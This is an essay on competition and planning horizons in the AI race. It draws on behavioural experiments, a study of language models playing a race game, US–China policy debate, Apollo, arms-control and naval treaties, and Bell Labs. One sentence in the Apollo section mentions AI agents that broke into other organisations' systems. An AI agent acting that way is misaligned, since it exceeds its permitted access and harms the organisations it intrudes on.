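People sometimes try less hard when they face more competitors. In *The N-Effect*, Garcia and Tor (2009) asked students to complete an easy quiz as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Some believed they were competing with 10 people and others with 100. The fastest 20 percent would win $5 in both cases, so the odds of winning were the same. Those facing 10 competitors took about 29 seconds on average, compared with about 33 for those facing 100. Garcia and Tor explain this by social comparison, which weakens as the number of competitors grows. Frontier AI has far fewer serious competitors than either group. Rivalry also attaches to particular opponents, so OpenAI and Anthropic may watch each other just as closely however many other companies enter.

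Cooperation seems to weaken with only a few rivals. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people run imaginary firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. The firms all earn more if they all restrict output, but each can gain by producing more while the others hold back. Pairs sometimes managed to restrict output. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that pursue only their own profit, and groups of four or five never held back. AI developers face a similar choice about how fast to move, so going from two developers to four could make restraint much harder. But the players could not talk to each other, while AI executives can negotiate in public.

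The two findings are compatible, because people in a larger group may care less about beating any one opponent and still find it harder to restrain themselves collectively.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) extended Fernández Domingos and Han's game about a race between AI companies to as many as five players, with language models as the players. Two small OpenAI models played 180 races against copies of themselves, choosing Unsafe at the following rates.

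| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The rate did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players in either model. Changing the number of players altered the rate by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by at least 60.

Even the small differences may not be due to the number of rivals. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point per round with two players, a third of a point with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. The prompts also became longer, the study had no matched two-player race for comparison, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. Pham and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found an effect of group size.

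Another check tested whether a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Qwen didn't play in the larger races, so the check doesn't show how well the two OpenAI models understood them. In a separate test, giving players the correct arithmetic raised their rate of Unsafe moves from 52 to 61 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

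In a race with at least three players, a player can also be in the middle, neither leading nor last. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its moves when leading, 30 percent when in the middle and 33 percent when last, so its behavior in the middle was closer to its behavior when last. This is only weak evidence, because the order reversed when the prompt described the player as fond of risk, and because choosing Unsafe partly determined a player's position.

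The number of rivals may matter less than who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated developers that either always or never took precautions. When everyone raced everyone, skipping precautions made a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster was between about 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development tended to win even though all would have been better off safe. Limiting every developer to the same small number of competitors changed little. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. However, the simulations had at least 100 developers, and the small group at the frontier of AI is closer to the case in which everyone races everyone.

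### Three kinds of rival for an American laboratory

A leading American laboratory competes with other American laboratories, Chinese developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. According to NDTV, ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, while the major American laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12. A developer that reconsidered its plans after each launch would be doing so almost every day.

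Spending three months on testing affects a laboratory's position differently depending on the rival. Another American laboratory of equal strength could release two or three models in that time and take customers. Chinese developers learn partly from released American models, so a delay also gives them less to learn from during those months. Open-weight models mainly threaten revenue, because a company can't charge as much for a capability once customers can get it elsewhere for free.

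Open weights also limit what an agreement can achieve. Developers can agree not to release the next model, but they can't recall copies of the last one. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards, whatever the original developer promised. Overtaking the frontier is much harder, since it also takes a great deal of computing power. A pause can therefore survive the existence of open models that are some way behind, although it will not make those models safe. (Gan's result that full publication would end the contest doesn't apply here, because it requires the leaders to publish everything immediately.)

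### "The Chinese won't pause"

The most common argument against slowing down in the United States is that China would carry on. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes it as "if we don't build it, they will." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar case against a moratorium.

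The argument against an American slowdown assumes that China will race whatever the United States does, that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, and that losing the lead would be worse than the danger of racing. If all three assumptions are true, a slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone much safer.

There is good evidence that China doesn't want a general slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for a law requiring companies to report incidents. Speakers at the forum saw room to cooperate with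 the United States on safety. These are advisers' views, and neither country could easily check whether the other was obeying such limits. Still, these views leave more room for agreement than Bessent's statement suggests.

Whether China agrees to slow down may also depend on how Americans propose it. Amodei's September essay called for pacing but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts quoted by Qi, a writer for the state-run *Global Times*, concluded that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Chip controls may be necessary to preserve the American lead, but they make it harder to present a slowdown as a shared sacrifice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes an opponent more likely to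 race. If so, Americans who race because they believe China will never pause could make China less likely to pause.

The assumption that America would lose its lead if it slowed down is the easiest to quantify. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and adds roughly two months because American laboratories keep their best models private for longer. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them about a 13-month lead. On this account, Chinese developers have closed about half of that gap by learning from American work, especially by training on the outputs of American models.

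If every American laboratory stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven to nine months at their present pace. They would probably take longer, because they would soon run out of new American models to learn from. Longer testing before release might not shrink the American lead, since Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to start learning from each model. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead.

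That conclusion relies on little evidence about how much Chinese developers gain from American models, and those gains may be falling. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data these developers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the safeguards work, delaying a release holds Chinese developers back less than it used to, but the American lead should also grow without any delay.

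A larger lead may never seem large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Amodei has put the lead at six to twelve months, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*, and treats it as the limit on how much democracies can slow down. Qian argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, such as its electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's but can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Qian thinks the problem is now more about psychology than capability, which would be an effect of race exposure. But some of the worry, like the developer's worry about rival C, is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because benchmarks can't measure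 unreleased models.

Even if China races regardless, an American race can add to the danger. Rendall and colleagues describe a global game of Russian roulette in which several powers each accept a risk of losing control. If each country's project carried an independent 10 percent chance of a worldwide catastrophe, one project would create a risk of 10 percent, two a risk of 19 percent and five a risk of 41 percent. With two projects, China's refusal to stop would account for 10 percentage points of the risk, and the United States would be responsible for the other nine. Someone might still accept that added risk if they thought a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, or that an American lead would make the Chinese project less dangerous.

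The argument about China also doesn't apply to each laboratory's closest rivals, which are American. If only one laboratory tested for three months, another American laboratory could overtake it. A rule requiring all American laboratories to test for three months would reduce their lead over China by at most three months.

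## How earlier races between states shortened and lengthened planning

Long before AI, governments argued that they couldn't slow down because a rival wouldn't, and some of them slowed down anyway. Their races are easier to study than the present one because we know how they ended and many of the archives are open. The comparison with companies is imperfect, though, because a government that loses a race rarely goes bankrupt and can sign a treaty with its rival, whereas companies that agree to hold back together may break competition law.

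### How far ahead leaders look

Political scientists who thought about leaders' patience mostly borrowed exponential discounting from economics. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, objected that people discount the near future more steeply than the far future, so they often change their minds as a date approaches. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, had argued in the 1980s that rivals who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Streich and Levy added steeper discounting of the near future to that game, they found that cooperation is harder than Axelrod suggested.

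The repeated game between two developers described earlier, in which restraint paid if the next round's weight $w$ was at least 0.5, shows why. Suppose a leader also multiplies the value of every future round by $\beta$, a number below one, simply because it isn't now. Restraint then pays only if

$$w \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.67. A leader whose $w$ is 0.6 would cheat, because cheating is worth 5.75 and restraint 5.25. But the same leader would favour an agreement that starts next round, because the extra markdown then applies equally to keeping it and breaking it. When that round came, the leader would want to break it. A promise to slow down later is therefore weak evidence of patience, even if it is sincere.

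The evidence for this habit comes mainly from studies of individuals, not from government records, and a cabinet may be more or less patient than its members.

In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein (2017) argued that great powers often cooperate with the states that are about to overtake them because of short time horizons. Confronting a rising state requires sacrifices now, while the threat lies years away. Edelstein found far more cooperation, especially early in a rival's rise, than predicted by the usual theory that a declining power should fight early, while it can still win. In the 1920s, Britain was too absorbed in its economic problems to deal with a possible long-term threat from Germany, and the two countries cooperated more than one might expect. Edelstein's other cases include the rise of Germany under Bismarck, Britain's response to the rise of the United States, and the early Cold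 War.

A short horizon undermines cooperation in Streich and Levy's repeated game, where cheating brings an immediate gain, but encourages it in Edelstein's cases, where a declining power gains immediately from trading with its rival and leaving the quarrel for later. In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein extended the argument to arms sales, since a state may sell weapons for a quick benefit and face the consequences years later. A short-sighted government might similarly sell advanced chips to a country it regards as a rival in AI, while a short-sighted developer might break an agreement on longer testing.

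Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review of the book, objects that Edelstein gives no way to measure leaders' time horizons. This is a serious problem because, without such a measure, researchers may infer a short horizon from the same cooperation it is supposed to explain. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years, and it didn't abandon this Ten Year Rule until 1932. The rule is unusually direct evidence of when Britain expected a war, but it doesn't show how much the government cared about the distant future, because a very patient government that felt sure of peace would also have cut its military spending.

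Edelstein also leaves open whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its leader. The Moon race suggests that a deadline can determine how far ahead a state plans, even after the leader who set it is no longer in office.

### The Moon race

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet success prompted a plan more than eight years long, partly because a country that is behind has good reason to choose a distant goal if the choice is open to it. The Soviet Union had more powerful rockets and would probably have won any contest that ended soon. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that a Moon landing offered the United States a much better chance, because neither country had a rocket nearly large enough for it.

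NASA kept its deadline for a Moon landing even as the work fell behind. Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that a NASA study begun in 1963 put the odds of meeting the deadline at about one in ten. George Mueller, who had just taken charge of crewed flight, responded by cutting the number of test flights. NASA would launch the complete Saturn V rocket from the start instead of testing it one stage at a time. North American Aviation, the main contractor for the spacecraft, delivered the first command module on schedule in August 1966, but NASA's engineers found nearly 20,000 failures, errors and omissions in it.

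On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo command module killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal that nobody had classified as hazardous. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew couldn't open the hatch.

Investigators found many signs of haste. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* notes that staff received 209 pages of changes to the test procedure the evening before the test, and that 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding when NASA took delivery of the module. Floyd Thompson, the Board's chairman, told senators in testimony published in the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident* that an inspection for flammable material was due within days after the test. That inspection might have made the cabin safer if it had taken place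 before the astronauts entered for the first pure-oxygen test on the pad.

Neither inquiry, however, blamed the schedule. The Review Board found that late changes to the procedure had not contributed to the accident. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributed the failure to overconfidence after years of safe tests with pure oxygen. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the Board, told senators that in five years at NASA he knew of no case in which time or money had been put ahead of crew safety. A leak of about five drops of coolant, for example, had been enough to send a whole unit back to the contractor and delay the launch. But Borman and most of the other Board members worked for NASA, and Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* records that members of Congress questioned why the Board had not examined weaknesses in management.

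The best evidence that the schedule was at fault comes from James Webb, NASA's administrator. In November 1967 testimony that the Senate committee quotes in a footnote, Webb said the redesigned spacecraft drew on lessons from the fire and on knowledge NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material from the cabin. Either overconfidence or a short horizon could explain why NASA had not removed it earlier. If managers thought a fire very unlikely, removing the material would not have seemed worth a delay.

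No American crew flew for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. NASA first expected a delay of about a year, then extended it as the redesign grew. Engineers built a hatch that opened quickly and removed or replaced much of the flammable material. NASA also created a flight safety office independent of the programme's managers. Like the AI developers that paused training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, NASA stopped because of a specific failure and had a specific list of things to fix.

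The halt set NASA back less than its length suggests. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's official history, as reproduced by Apollo Explorer, notes that it allowed more time for work on the lunar module, the Saturn V and the computers, which were also behind. The Soviet Union, NASA's main rival, also stopped launching crews after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967, and did not resume until October 1968. NASA could not have foreseen the Soviet pause in January, so it doesn't explain why NASA halted its own flights, but it may have made the long delay easier to accept.

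NASA kept its 1969 deadline after the fire. The Senate committee wrote that safety must come first even at the expense of target dates, but it also called the target date essential to managing the programme. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that NASA should not treat 1969 as immutable. The accident lengthened testing, but because the deadline stayed the same, the time NASA spent on safety in 1967 left less time for the remaining work.

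### The decision to send Apollo 8 round the Moon

By August 1968, NASA had less than 17 months left to meet its deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of 1969. The Apollo 8 crew was supposed to test the lunar module in Earth orbit, but the module would not be ready until early 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending the crew to the Moon without it.

According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Low asked for a flight plan on 7 August and discussed the idea with managers from NASA's main centres two days later. On 14 August they took it to Thomas Paine, the agency's deputy administrator. Paine reminded them that they had recently been unsure whether it was safe to put a crew on the next Saturn V. Donald Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, answered that this was the only chance to get to the Moon before the end of 1969. Low said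 that if Apollo 7 succeeded, "there is no other choice."

Another choice was to wait for the lunar module and accept a greater risk of missing the deadline. In a study of decisions in international conflicts, Dvir (2021) proposed that people with short time horizons consider fewer and less varied options. Low's answer fits that hypothesis, but one remark at the end of a meeting is not enough to test it.

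The proposal shocked Webb. He allowed preparations to begin but withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft with a crew in Earth orbit, which it did in October. Apollo 8 left for the Moon on 21 December, about 19 weeks after Low asked for a flight plan. The crew had no lunar module to fall back on if their main engine failed. (In 1970 a lunar module's engine helped bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after an explosion in their spacecraft.) But Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, considered the flight the least risky of all the Apollo plans. The decision also served longer-term plans, because the flight gave NASA the experience of navigation and communication at lunar distances that it needed for a landing.

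According to many accounts, NASA changed the Apollo 8 mission because it learned that the Soviet Union was about to send people round the Moon. Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, said so repeatedly. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as recalling that CIA intelligence about a Soviet attempt before the end of the year "was the reason for the change in our mission". The CIA also claimed credit for the likely flight in a memo from October 1968.

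The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* weighs this evidence and concludes that the Apollo schedule drove the decision. Neither NASA's official records on the subject nor Low's diary mentions Soviet plans. Secrecy could explain only part of that omission, because newspapers also covered the Soviet flights. Low had wanted an early flight to lunar orbit since late 1967, and in April 1968 the CIA still thought a crewed Soviet attempt was more likely in 1969 than in 1968. The uncrewed Zond 5 made the first successful Soviet flight around the Moon and back in September, a month after the meetings, so it could have affected only the final approval in November. NASA's *50 Years Ago, Apollo 8 is GO for the Moon!* says only that recent Soviet flights "may have provided additional pressure".

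The lunar module's delay explains the timing of Low's proposal better than any report from the CIA, so news of a rival only partly explains why NASA's horizon shortened again after an accident had lengthened it. The Soviet Union still influenced the decision indirectly, because NASA was working to a date that Kennedy had chosen in order to beat it. A deadline adopted during a race can keep people hurrying years later, whatever the rival is doing by then. Zond 6 lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return in November 1968, and the Soviet Union never sent a crew to the Moon.

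### From the Cuban missile crisis to the 1972 agreements

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, Washington and Moscow spent thirteen days trying to avoid a war. They could hardly plan beyond the next day. Washington needed about twelve hours just to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. It could give leaders a few more hours to think in a crisis, but it did not slow the building of weapons.

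The first agreement to restrain the weapons themselves followed in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their informal pause, begun in 1958, had collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Talks on a complete ban then stalled over inspections. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, and each side could detect most of the banned tests without entering the other's territory.

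Shared fear helped produce the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both leaders, and the public had worried for years about radioactive fallout in milk and other food. But the crisis also intensified the race. Soviet leaders felt that weakness had forced them to back down, and the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet missile force grew rapidly for the rest of the decade. Testing didn't slow for long either, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of the later ones underground.

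The missile build-up made further agreement easier once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A freeze in 1963 would have kept the Soviet Union in second place, so it had little reason to accept one. The United States stopped adding land-based long-range missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054. This looks a little like the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a follower races until it catches up and then both sides hold back. By 1970, each country could also destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few hundred more missiles would have changed little. This weakened the contest incentive.

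In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Military planners who had misjudged the Soviet force during the missile gap could now plan around a known limit. A project that takes five years to produce results is easier to justify when a rival can't unexpectedly expand its force in that time.

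Satellites made this possible, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. The agreements covered launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't count. The United States had already begun to fit several warheads to each missile, and its stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. An AI agreement built the same way might cap large data centres, which outsiders can see, and leave developers competing harder over training methods, which are hidden from outsiders.

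Fear, parity and checking don't seem to have been equally necessary. The United States was far ahead when the 1963 treaty was signed, so agreement was possible without parity. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no real means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. By contrast, when the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American satellites spotted it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This comparison is good evidence for the value of checking, but it is not conclusive, because some Soviet officials believed that the United States was also cheating on biological weapons, and a radar is much easier to give up than a weapons programme.

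### Ten years without new battleships

Before the Cold War agreements bound two main rivals, another treaty had restrained five. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new and larger battleships that none of them could easily afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy. In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. He also named the ships that each of the three leading navies should scrap.

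The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 largely followed that proposal. With a few exceptions, its members could not start building new capital ships for ten years. It also limited the total tonnage of capital ships each power could eventually keep.

| Power | Limit on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

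The treaty covered every important naval power. The peace treaty of 1919 already restricted the German navy, and Russia's was in ruins, so no outside power was strong enough at sea to exploit the pause. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American limit partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan could then feel reasonably secure near its own shores with a smaller fleet.

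A navy that cheated on battleship limits would have needed three years or more to build each extra ship, in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so its rivals would have had time to respond. This is close to the condition in Fudenberg and Koh's model that hidden progress must be discovered before it creates a lead too large to close. A developer can train an AI model in months, and outsiders can see much less of the work.

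Competition soon moved to cruisers. The treaty limited their size and guns but not their number, and navies began building cruisers as large and heavily armed as it allowed. A conference in Geneva failed to solve the problem in 1927. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and to extend the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936.

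By then the arrangement was weakening. In 1929 Germany, which had never joined it, began building a small but powerful warship, the *Deutschland*. France responded in 1932 by starting a fast battleship, which the treaty allowed, and Italy followed with two larger ones in 1934. Many Japanese naval officers resented their country's lower limit. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, a few months after the government accepted the London terms, and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 worsened its relations with the other powers. In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the treaty.

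Governments knew when the limits would end, so they could prepare. Japan began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, while the treaty was still in force. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after it expired. The pause had long let governments budget without fearing a rival's next battleship, but that protection shrank as the end date approached.

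### What the cases have in common

The table sets the nuclear agreements on separate lines, because their causes and lifetimes differed.

| Case | Trigger for shorter planning | Trigger for longer planning | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon race | An approaching deadline, perhaps with reports of Soviet plans | The fire of January 1967 | More than 20 months without a crewed American flight |
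| Nuclear tests | The Soviet return to testing in 1961 | The Cuban crisis, fallout and tests that could be detected from afar | The 1963 ban is still in force, but underground testing continued for decades |
| Nuclear missiles | The Soviet build-up after Cuba | Rough parity and satellites | Five years for the freeze on launchers, 30 for the limits on missile defence |
| Battleships | Rival building plans after 1918, then Japan's withdrawal | High costs and a treaty that was easy to check | Almost 15 years |

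The accident affected planning for the shortest time. NASA resumed crewed flights once it had fixed the spacecraft, and nothing prevented it from hurrying again, whereas each treaty restrained rivals until it expired or a member left. This suggests that a pause after an incident will do little to lengthen an AI developer's planning horizon unless something else keeps its rivals from using the time. But under each treaty, competition moved to whatever remained unrestricted, so developers can pause one activity for a long time and still race in another.

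Four rows from three rivalries are too few to establish general rules, particularly when fear, cost, parity and checking often changed together. They are also here because they are famous, and people remember races that ended in a disaster, a triumph or a treaty better than those that faded away. Failed attempts at restraint deserve as much attention. In 1912 and 1913, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday" from building battleships. The ships were as easy to count as in 1922 and their cost burdened both countries, but Germany wasn't interested.

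## How competition changed the horizons of companies and their laboratories

A company's planning horizon is a little easier to measure than a government's, because a company's accounts show how long it expects its equipment to last. Souder, Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *A Behavioral Understanding of Investment Horizon and Firm Performance*, divided what each firm had paid for its buildings and machinery by the amount it wrote off in a year. A firm that owns $600 million of equipment and writes off $50 million a year expects it to last 12 years on average. Twelve years was also the median in their sample of about 2,300 American manufacturers between 1991 and 2011.

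A firm's measured horizon depends on its industry's technology as well as on its managers. The average was about 21 years in petroleum refining and 9 in precision instruments, so Souder and colleagues compared each firm with its own industry. A firm whose horizon was five years shorter than its industry's norm could expect a return on assets of about 1.8 percent the following year, compared with 3.3 percent for a firm at the norm. Returns peaked at 4.6 percent for horizons about ten years longer than the norm, then fell, perhaps because durable equipment can become obsolete before it wears out. Profitable firms may also find it easier to afford such equipment.

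Asset life would be a poor guide to an AI developer's planning horizon. Developers rent much of their computing power, and chips go out of date within a few years regardless of their owner's plans. Safety research is mostly a yearly expense, so it hardly affects a developer's average asset life.

Discount rates are another possible measure. In surveys cited by Souder and colleagues, the average firm used a rate about twice as high as its cost of capital would justify. Doubling the rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts the present value of 100 received in ten years from 37 to 14. Many companies would therefore turn down long projects even if they had no close rivals.

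### Missed targets and bad reviews

Souder and Bromiley (2012), in *Explaining temporal orientation*, used asset life to track individual firms over time. Firms bought longer-lived assets when they were doing well relative to their aspirations and shorter-lived ones when they were doing badly. A firm's aspirations usually depend partly on its own past results and partly on those of similar firms. A rival's success could therefore shorten a firm's horizon by raising its aspirations, even if the rival took none of its customers. An industry leader can also fall short of its own aspirations.

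Outside judgements also seem to affect a company's horizon. DesJardine and Bansal (2019), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, measured horizons by the language managers used in 3,136 quarterly calls with investors, held by 98 mining, oil and other extractive companies between 2006 and 2013. They concluded that a company's horizon shrinks more when financial analysts recommend selling its shares than it grows when they recommend buying. If so, a company that receives equal numbers of buy and sell recommendations will end up with a shorter horizon. Public rankings of AI models could have a similar effect on developers, who move up and down them every few weeks.

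However, managers may change how they talk before they change their plans. After a bad review, analysts are likely to ask what the company will do next quarter, and managers have to answer.

A company may even react to pressure on another company. *Why Are Corporate Investment Horizons Shrinking?*, by DesJardine, Shi and Cheng, argues that firms shorten their investment horizons after shareholders sue similar companies, because they want better short-term results before their own shareholders sue them too. As with race exposure, the news concerns another company, but managers also learn from it about the risk they face.

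Researchers have found it hard to combine such results because the studies measure different things. In a review, Wiersema, Koo and colleagues conclude that our understanding of what causes corporate short-termism is fragmented. The history of a single laboratory can show in more detail how short-termism arises, though not how often it arises that way.

### Bell Labs

For most of the twentieth century, the Bell System ran nearly all of America's telephone network as a regulated monopoly. Its parent company, AT&T, created Bell Laboratories in 1925. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), most local Bell companies paid for the laboratory's research through a levy on their revenue, which state regulators approved. Customers had no other telephone company to choose, so the money was secure. Over almost six decades, this funding supported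 work that led to the transistor, the laser, the solar cell and information theory.

The longer a research project takes, the more its value depends on the company keeping its customers. Suppose a project will bring a benefit of 100 in 15 years and the company's discount rate is 5 percent. The benefit is worth 47 today to a monopolist that is sure to keep its customers. If the company faces a 10 percent yearly hazard of losing them, and with them any use for the discovery, the value falls to 11. The same hazard lowers the value of a product that will be ready in two years from 90 to 74. Even modest competition could therefore lead a company to drop its longest projects while keeping most of its product development.

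The monopoly had serious drawbacks. Without rivals, the Bell System could wait for research to pay off, but it could also delay using the results. The National Research Council notes that the company adopted some of its own laboratory's inventions slowly or not at all, and that it long prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment.

At the start of 1984, after an antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, and most of the levy ended. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs but now had to compete with MCI and Sprint for long-distance customers. It had promised to continue "an extensive program of basic research", according to a 1983 magazine article, *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*. Begley's *Inside Bell Labs* describes a shareholder who wanted to know why AT&T was paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil instead of raising its dividend.

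Bell Labs did not collapse at once. The National Research Council reports figures that the researcher Michael Noll collected on Bell Labs and the laboratories that later split from it.

| Year | Researchers in the former Bell laboratories |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1,000 |
| 1981 | 1,200 |
| 1997 | about 1,920 |
| 2001 | 1,570 |

Spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. Consumer prices almost doubled over the same period, so unless those figures are already adjusted for inflation, nearly all of the rise is due to higher prices.

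The researchers' work changed before their number did. In *AT&T Research*, a post to a Unix history mailing list, a former Bell Labs researcher recalled that the decline became visible only around 1990. By then, senior managers had begun to treat researchers as a source of products. The writer blamed a general turn towards short-term profit in American business, and saw the urge to break up the company further as a symptom of it. The delay is also consistent with competition being the cause, since AT&T still had most of its long-distance customers in 1984 and lost them gradually.

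AT&T split again in the mid-1990s. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker, which spent roughly 1 percent of its revenue on the labs. The old levy had also tied research funding to revenue, but Lucent's revenue depended on beating other suppliers. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* argued around the turn of the century that the laboratory had become faster and better at business after cutting back fundamental science. The recovery didn't last. Physics Today's *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs* later reported that about 170 of its 850 staff did undirected research. Federico Capasso, a former head of physical research there, said that global competition had made it too expensive for companies to do long-term research outside their own business.

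Competition first led AT&T to commit to research, although its Bell Labs is often cited as proof that long-term research needs a monopoly. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* traces that commitment to the years before the First World War, when AT&T's original patents had expired and local telephone companies were threatening its lead. AT&T needed a better amplifier to offer calls across the continent, a service its small rivals could not match. Its monopoly then let it continue the research for decades.

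The break-up changed the structure of the business as well as the competition it faced. The old Bell System made equipment, ran the network and sold the service, so it could use almost any discovery about telephones. Its successors each did only part of this and had less use for unexpected discoveries. According to Time's *Like Building Refrigerators*, the question after 1984 was what purpose AT&T and its laboratory now served.

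### Fewer papers and more patents

Other large companies withdrew from science during the same period. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that publications by company scientists fell in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. Their 2015 draft, *Killing the Golden Goose?*, gives more detail on 1,014 American companies and the 312,000 scientific articles their employees helped write.

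| | 1980 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publishing scientific papers that year | 18% | about 5% |
| Companies obtaining patents that year | 15% | just under 25% |
| Gain in market value linked to 10% more publications | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gain in market value linked to 10% more patents | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Among companies that published at all, publication output fell by about 3 percent a year, or more than half over the period. Total research and development spending stayed at about 3 percent of sales, so the change did not show in overall budgets.

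Companies published fewer papers in basic journals, but not in applied ones. Arora and colleagues reason that if companies had been doing as much science as before and keeping it secret, papers in applied journals should have fallen most, since those are the most useful to competitors. Companies still wanted discoveries, and their patents cited scientific papers as often as ever, but they were less willing to make discoveries themselves and began to pay less for the scientific ability of firms they bought.

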